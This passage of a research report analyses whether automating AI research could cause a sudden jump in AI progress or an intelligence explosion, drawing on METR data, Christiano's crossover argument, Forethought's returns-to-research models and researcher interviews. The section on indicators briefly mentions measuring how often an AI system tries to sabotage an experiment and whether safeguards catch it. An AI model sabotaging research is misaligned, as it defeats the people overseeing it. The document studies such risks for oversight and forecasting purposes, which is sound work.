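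Companies also choose what to disclose. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals from METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. By his reasoning, a laboratory that found a way to make agents much better at research would have most reason to withhold the details outsiders would need to recognise a catch-up jump.

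Researchers can gather some evidence without any company's permission. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. These discoveries can show that AI is having an effect, but usually only after people have found, checked and published them, which may be months after AI became able to help make them.

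### Indicators that could reveal a jump early

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside groups could track. Five come from experiments, two from surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from how a company organises itself. Some concern human oversight of AI research, such as how often an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment and how often the company's safeguards would catch it. The following indicators seem most relevant to a jump.

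| Indicator | What a sudden change would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research work | A jump in ability | Most current tests cover software engineering |
| Defects in AI-written work under the same level of human review | AI is nearing a point where people can check less | People disagree about what counts as a defect in a research paper |
| How researchers spend their time | A jump in usefulness | Priorities can change for other reasons |
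| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Research judgement is passing to AI | Answers are subjective and commercially sensitive |
| Computing power needed for a given score | A change in the pace of progress | It does not identify the cause |
| Number of researchers employed | AI is replacing staff | It may change late or in the wrong direction |

Tests could give the earliest warning, because a laboratory can run them before its researchers change how they work. But they would have to cover the parts of research where a backlog might exist. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call for more tests of how well AI systems generate ideas and choose between them. The tests of 2026 could easily miss a jump in either skill.

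A fall in serious errors could give advance notice that agents are nearing a usefulness threshold. Suppose a laboratory regularly examined a random sample of its agents' analyses in the same way, and the share with serious errors fell from 10 per cent to 1. Researchers might soon stop checking most analyses, and the agents would become far more useful without any further improvement. Records of how researchers spent their time would show whether they had stopped checking.

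AI's role in high-stakes decisions is the most direct sign of progress in open-ended research. The proposed survey would cover, for instance, whether AI drew up the options for a training run and whether staff adopted its recommendation without significant changes. OpenAI's question about where ideas come from is a small step toward measuring this, and it avoids the weakness of counting the text that agents write.

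The computing power needed to reach a fixed score is close to the measure that Christiano suggested in 2021. It would show faster progress but could miss a new ability, since reaching 50 per cent on a test may take less computing power while the best score stays at 75. The number of researchers is a poor early signal, because people may become more valuable as AI does more of the work around them, and a company might hire more researchers until shortly before it needs far fewer.

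How often companies report affects how soon outsiders would learn of a jump. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the computing-power measure as a year-on-year change. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given score normally falls fourfold a year, and that an imported method delivers an extra year's worth of progress in a month. An annual figure would show a sixteenfold fall, but perhaps not until eleven months later. Quarterly figures would show a 5.7-fold fall instead of the usual 1.4-fold, and outsiders would see it within about three months.

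The most revealing indicators are often those that companies least want to publish. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets but could hide a jump. If AI's part in decisions rose by 50 percentage points at one of five equally large laboratories and stayed the same at the other four, the industry average would rise by only 10 points.

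## What a jump would do to the pace of AI progress

AI systems could become much better at research within months without speeding up AI progress by nearly as much. Christiano gave a general argument that progress would not leap even when AI took over all of AI research. A catch-up jump is one of the few things that could make that argument fail.

### The crossover argument

Christiano compared how fast people can improve AI with how fast AI systems can. People start out faster. At the crossover, when AI systems overtake people, the two must be equally fast, so AI can't take over at a pace far above the old one. If AI systems could already improve AI that fast, they would have overtaken people sooner.

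Christiano illustrated this with the time that AI output takes to double. In his example, output doubles once a year for several years while people do the work. Then AI takes over, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. The drop from twelve months to six fits the argument, because adding equal contributions from people and AI doubles the pace. Christiano thought this sequence was extreme and fairly unlikely, because in it people and AI systems work separately, and he expected them to get more done together.

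A smooth crossover can still lead to very fast progress. If the doublings after the takeover took six months, three months, six weeks and so on without interruption, they would all happen within a year.

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that an AI system able to improve itself explosively in two hours would come after one that could do it in two years. They disagreed about whether the gap would be more than two years, which would give the slower system time to finish first. Christiano guessed that the time required halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess the faster system would come about 13 years after the slower one. To arrive before the slower system finished, it would have to be about 11 years ahead of that trend, slightly more than the ten-year lead that Christiano finally estimated for AlphaGo's strongest successor.

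### Jumping over the crossover

The crossover argument assumes that AI-driven improvement speeds up gradually. Suppose people working alone would double the quality of AI systems once a year, while AI systems working alone would double it at a pace that itself doubles every year. The table shows their combined pace and how it would change if AI systems suddenly gained two or five years' worth of skill at AI research. All figures are multiples of the human pace.

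| AI-driven pace before the jump | Combined pace before | After a two-year jump | After a five-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 17 |
| 1 (the crossover) | 2 | 5 | 33 |

In the first row, a two-year jump brings AI closer to the crossover but not up to it. A five-year jump takes AI past it, and the combined pace rises from 1.1 to 5 without a period when people and AI contribute equally. The laboratories' attention makes the smaller jump more likely than the larger one, and a small jump matters most when the crossover is already near.

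METR's October estimate that AI use was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 makes the crossover look closer than it is. Subtracting the pace of 1 without AI would put the AI-driven pace at 0.7, not far below the crossover. But AI was mostly assisting people at the time, and Anthropic's systems would have achieved much less on their own.

The larger numbers in the table are also based on the assumption that only skill limits research. A pace of 33 would mean 33 doublings a year, and no laboratory could train new models that often.

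### The transition and its delays

In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat AI's takeover of AI research as a period of transition. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might change as AI becomes more capable. They compare how much 1 per cent more human researchers would speed up AI progress with how much 1 per cent more AI systems would. The transition begins when the speed-up from more AI systems passes a tenth of the speed-up from more human researchers, and ends when it passes nine tenths.

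For example, if 1 per cent more people would speed up progress by 0.5 per cent, the transition starts when 1 per cent more AI systems would speed it up by 0.05 per cent. It ends when the figure for AI systems reaches 0.45 per cent, assuming the figure for people stays the same. Davidson and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary, and they think the transition could take anywhere from months to decades.

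After a jump, progress would probably be fastest in software, meaning everything that improves AI apart from the chips. Better chip designs take many months to manufacture, and new factories take years to build. The main delay in software is the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model. Post-training is quicker, so its improvements could arrive sooner.

Davidson and colleagues also expect a gradual transition because AI systems will learn to do different research tasks at different times. A catch-up jump would weaken this reason but not the other one. If AI systems gained most of the missing skills at once from an imported method, the transition could still take about as long as a training run, or somewhat less if post-training were enough.

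They distinguish the length of the transition from the initial speed-up, which is how much faster progress is at the end of the transition than at the start. For software, they report estimates of 2 to 20 times, which they describe as very speculative. At 20 times the old pace, five years of progress would take three months. A model that took three months to train would be as out of date when finished as a five-year-old model is today. Laboratories would have to shorten training runs or rely on updating existing models.

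After a jump, the number of researchers would limit AI progress much less. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while a leading AI company employs thousands of people. They divide the 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI could generate each day by the 500,000 that a model produces when doing research that would take a person up to a day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all of that capacity for research.

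### Whether progress keeps accelerating

A jump could speed up AI progress once, after which the pace might keep rising, hold steady or fall again. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles output, and progress accelerates after full automation. If r is 1, the pace holds steady, and if r is below 1, it slows.

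World population is a historical example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so each doubling took less time than the last.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent interval is entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

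Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They begin with a laboratory that has fully automated its research but still progresses at today's pace, at which software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. In their model,

pace of progress ∝ A^(λ − β), and r = λ ÷ β

where A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which take roughly 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

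The result also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew quickly during the period the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power. The last column below shows their calculation with λ set to 1, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress.

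| r | Months until progress is ten times faster, with β = 1.01 | Months, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60 | 66 |
| 1.2 | 31 | 37 |
| 1.39 (average of the estimates) | 17 | 23 |
| 1.9 | 9 | 14 |

A value barely above 1 therefore leads to slow acceleration. This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, where going from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. Just above the threshold, the nuclear reaction grows quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI models takes months.

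Other estimates of r are similar but no more precise. Forethought cites one estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and another review that puts r between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for limited experiments. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that agents use, so the true value could be higher. But r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

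Researchers have mostly tested this kind of model on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table. Taken literally, the model implies infinite progress in a finite time if r stays above 1.

### A single gain or continuing acceleration

A catch-up jump raises the starting pace in these calculations but does not raise r. Suppose a jump completed the automation of AI research and made progress five times as fast as today.

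With the average estimate of r, the pace would reach ten times today's in about two months instead of 17. If r were 0.8, the pace would fall after the jump and return to today's level in about two years. Software would still improve as much in those two years as it would in more than four years at today's pace.

These cases would be hard to tell apart at first, because progress would be five times as fast in both. A laboratory would have to see whether the next few doublings each took more or less time than the first.

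Tom Cunningham and colleagues study the same distinction in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. If so, a modest jump could take AI past it. The acceleration might still be slow at first, as in the top row of the table.

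Better measurements would require data that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues want to know how these companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Experiments and missing skills

None of these calculations of acceleration includes a limit on computing power for experiments. Suppose a useful test of a new training method needs 1 per cent of a laboratory's processors for a month. The laboratory can run at most 1,200 such tests a year, however many researchers it has.

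More efficient software may not solve the problem. It reduces the computing power each test needs, but it also lets laboratories train more advanced models on the same processors, and testing an idea for those models may take more computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and they may find ways to do so more reliably.

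The effect of a jump would therefore depend on which skill improved. If agents became much better at writing and running experiments, they would mainly lengthen the queue for processors. The laboratory would learn more from the same 1,200 tests if agents became much better at choosing experiments and interpreting disappointing results. AI systems are weakest at this kind of judgement, so a jump there would probably speed up progress more than an equally large jump in engineering.

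Training data could also become a limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress beyond 2028. AI research is less affected than most fields because agents can generate new data by running experiments, but those experiments also need processors.

People would have to do any research tasks that AI systems still could not, and by Amdahl's law those tasks would limit the overall speed-up. Progress could still accelerate, because the share of tasks left to people can keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research in which automation that is fast enough leads to explosive growth, even though some tasks are hard to automate.

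### More skills or more workers

Chan and colleagues' model measures AI progress with a single number, so in the model, enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separately measures capability, the share of research tasks AI systems can do, and efficiency, the amount of research they produce on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

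Improving only one of these soon stops helping. If AI systems become more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the work left to people holds everything back. If they learn new tasks but become no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more of them. Tadepalli's formula for total research output is

R = [a^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

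where a is capability, X is the amount of work AI systems can supply, L is the amount people can supply, and σ says how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Once a passes X ÷ (L + X), output stops at L + X, because everyone is fully occupied. The table uses his central value of 0.61 for σ and gives output as a multiple of what people would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 10 times as much work as people | AI supplies 20 times as much |
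|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 20 |

In the middle column, a jump in capability from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies research output by 2.6. After that, learning further tasks adds almost nothing, because people and AI systems together can produce at most 11. Doubling efficiency would add a great deal at that point, though it would have added very little before the jump.

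Tadepalli then estimates a separate r for each kind of improvement, and both must be above 1 for lasting acceleration. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories:

r for efficiency = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

His estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI systems can take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Efficiency, at 1.07, is therefore more likely to be the limit, and it is only just high enough. With an r that low, progress in Chan and colleagues' model would take more than seven years to become ten times faster.

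Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions and found that both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends above all on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced lasting acceleration, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

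If a catch-up jump enabled AI systems to do every research task, lasting acceleration would depend only on the efficiency condition. That condition held in 56 per cent of these simulations, which suggests that such a jump would raise the share with lasting acceleration by only seven percentage points.

A jump might matter more than that for two reasons. First, Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as an efficiency gain, so an imported method that improved agents' work on tasks they already do would help with the tighter limit. Second, METR's tasks mostly have definite answers. If AI systems are improving more slowly at open-ended research, capability may be the real limit, and a jump could remove it.

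Tadepalli does not account for the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models. Including this constraint would make lasting acceleration less likely, with or without a jump.

### What researchers expect

Forethought put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. The estimate rose to 75 per cent if AI also improved chip technology, and to 90 per cent if AI and robots built the chips as well. These are rough personal estimates that leave out regulation and other deliberate attempts to slow AI. The routes with higher odds would also take longer to start, because factories take a long time to build.

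AI researchers disagree about acceleration even when they expect AI to automate their work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and in 11 they mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

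Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Both groups have reasons to favor the view they hold. Companies attract people who believe in rapid progress and benefit from investors who share that belief. Some academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a person's reputation.

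The interviews are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. The interviews also took place before the agents of 2026 had changed how the laboratories work. The reasons participants gave for their views are more useful.

Seventeen participants described a gradual path in which AI systems first help with programming, then handle parts of a project, and finally do research on their own. One company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly work when somebody tries it. Another thought a model would pass a threshold once it could judge its own answers, and that the shortage of human time would then stop holding research back.

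Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI systems could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.
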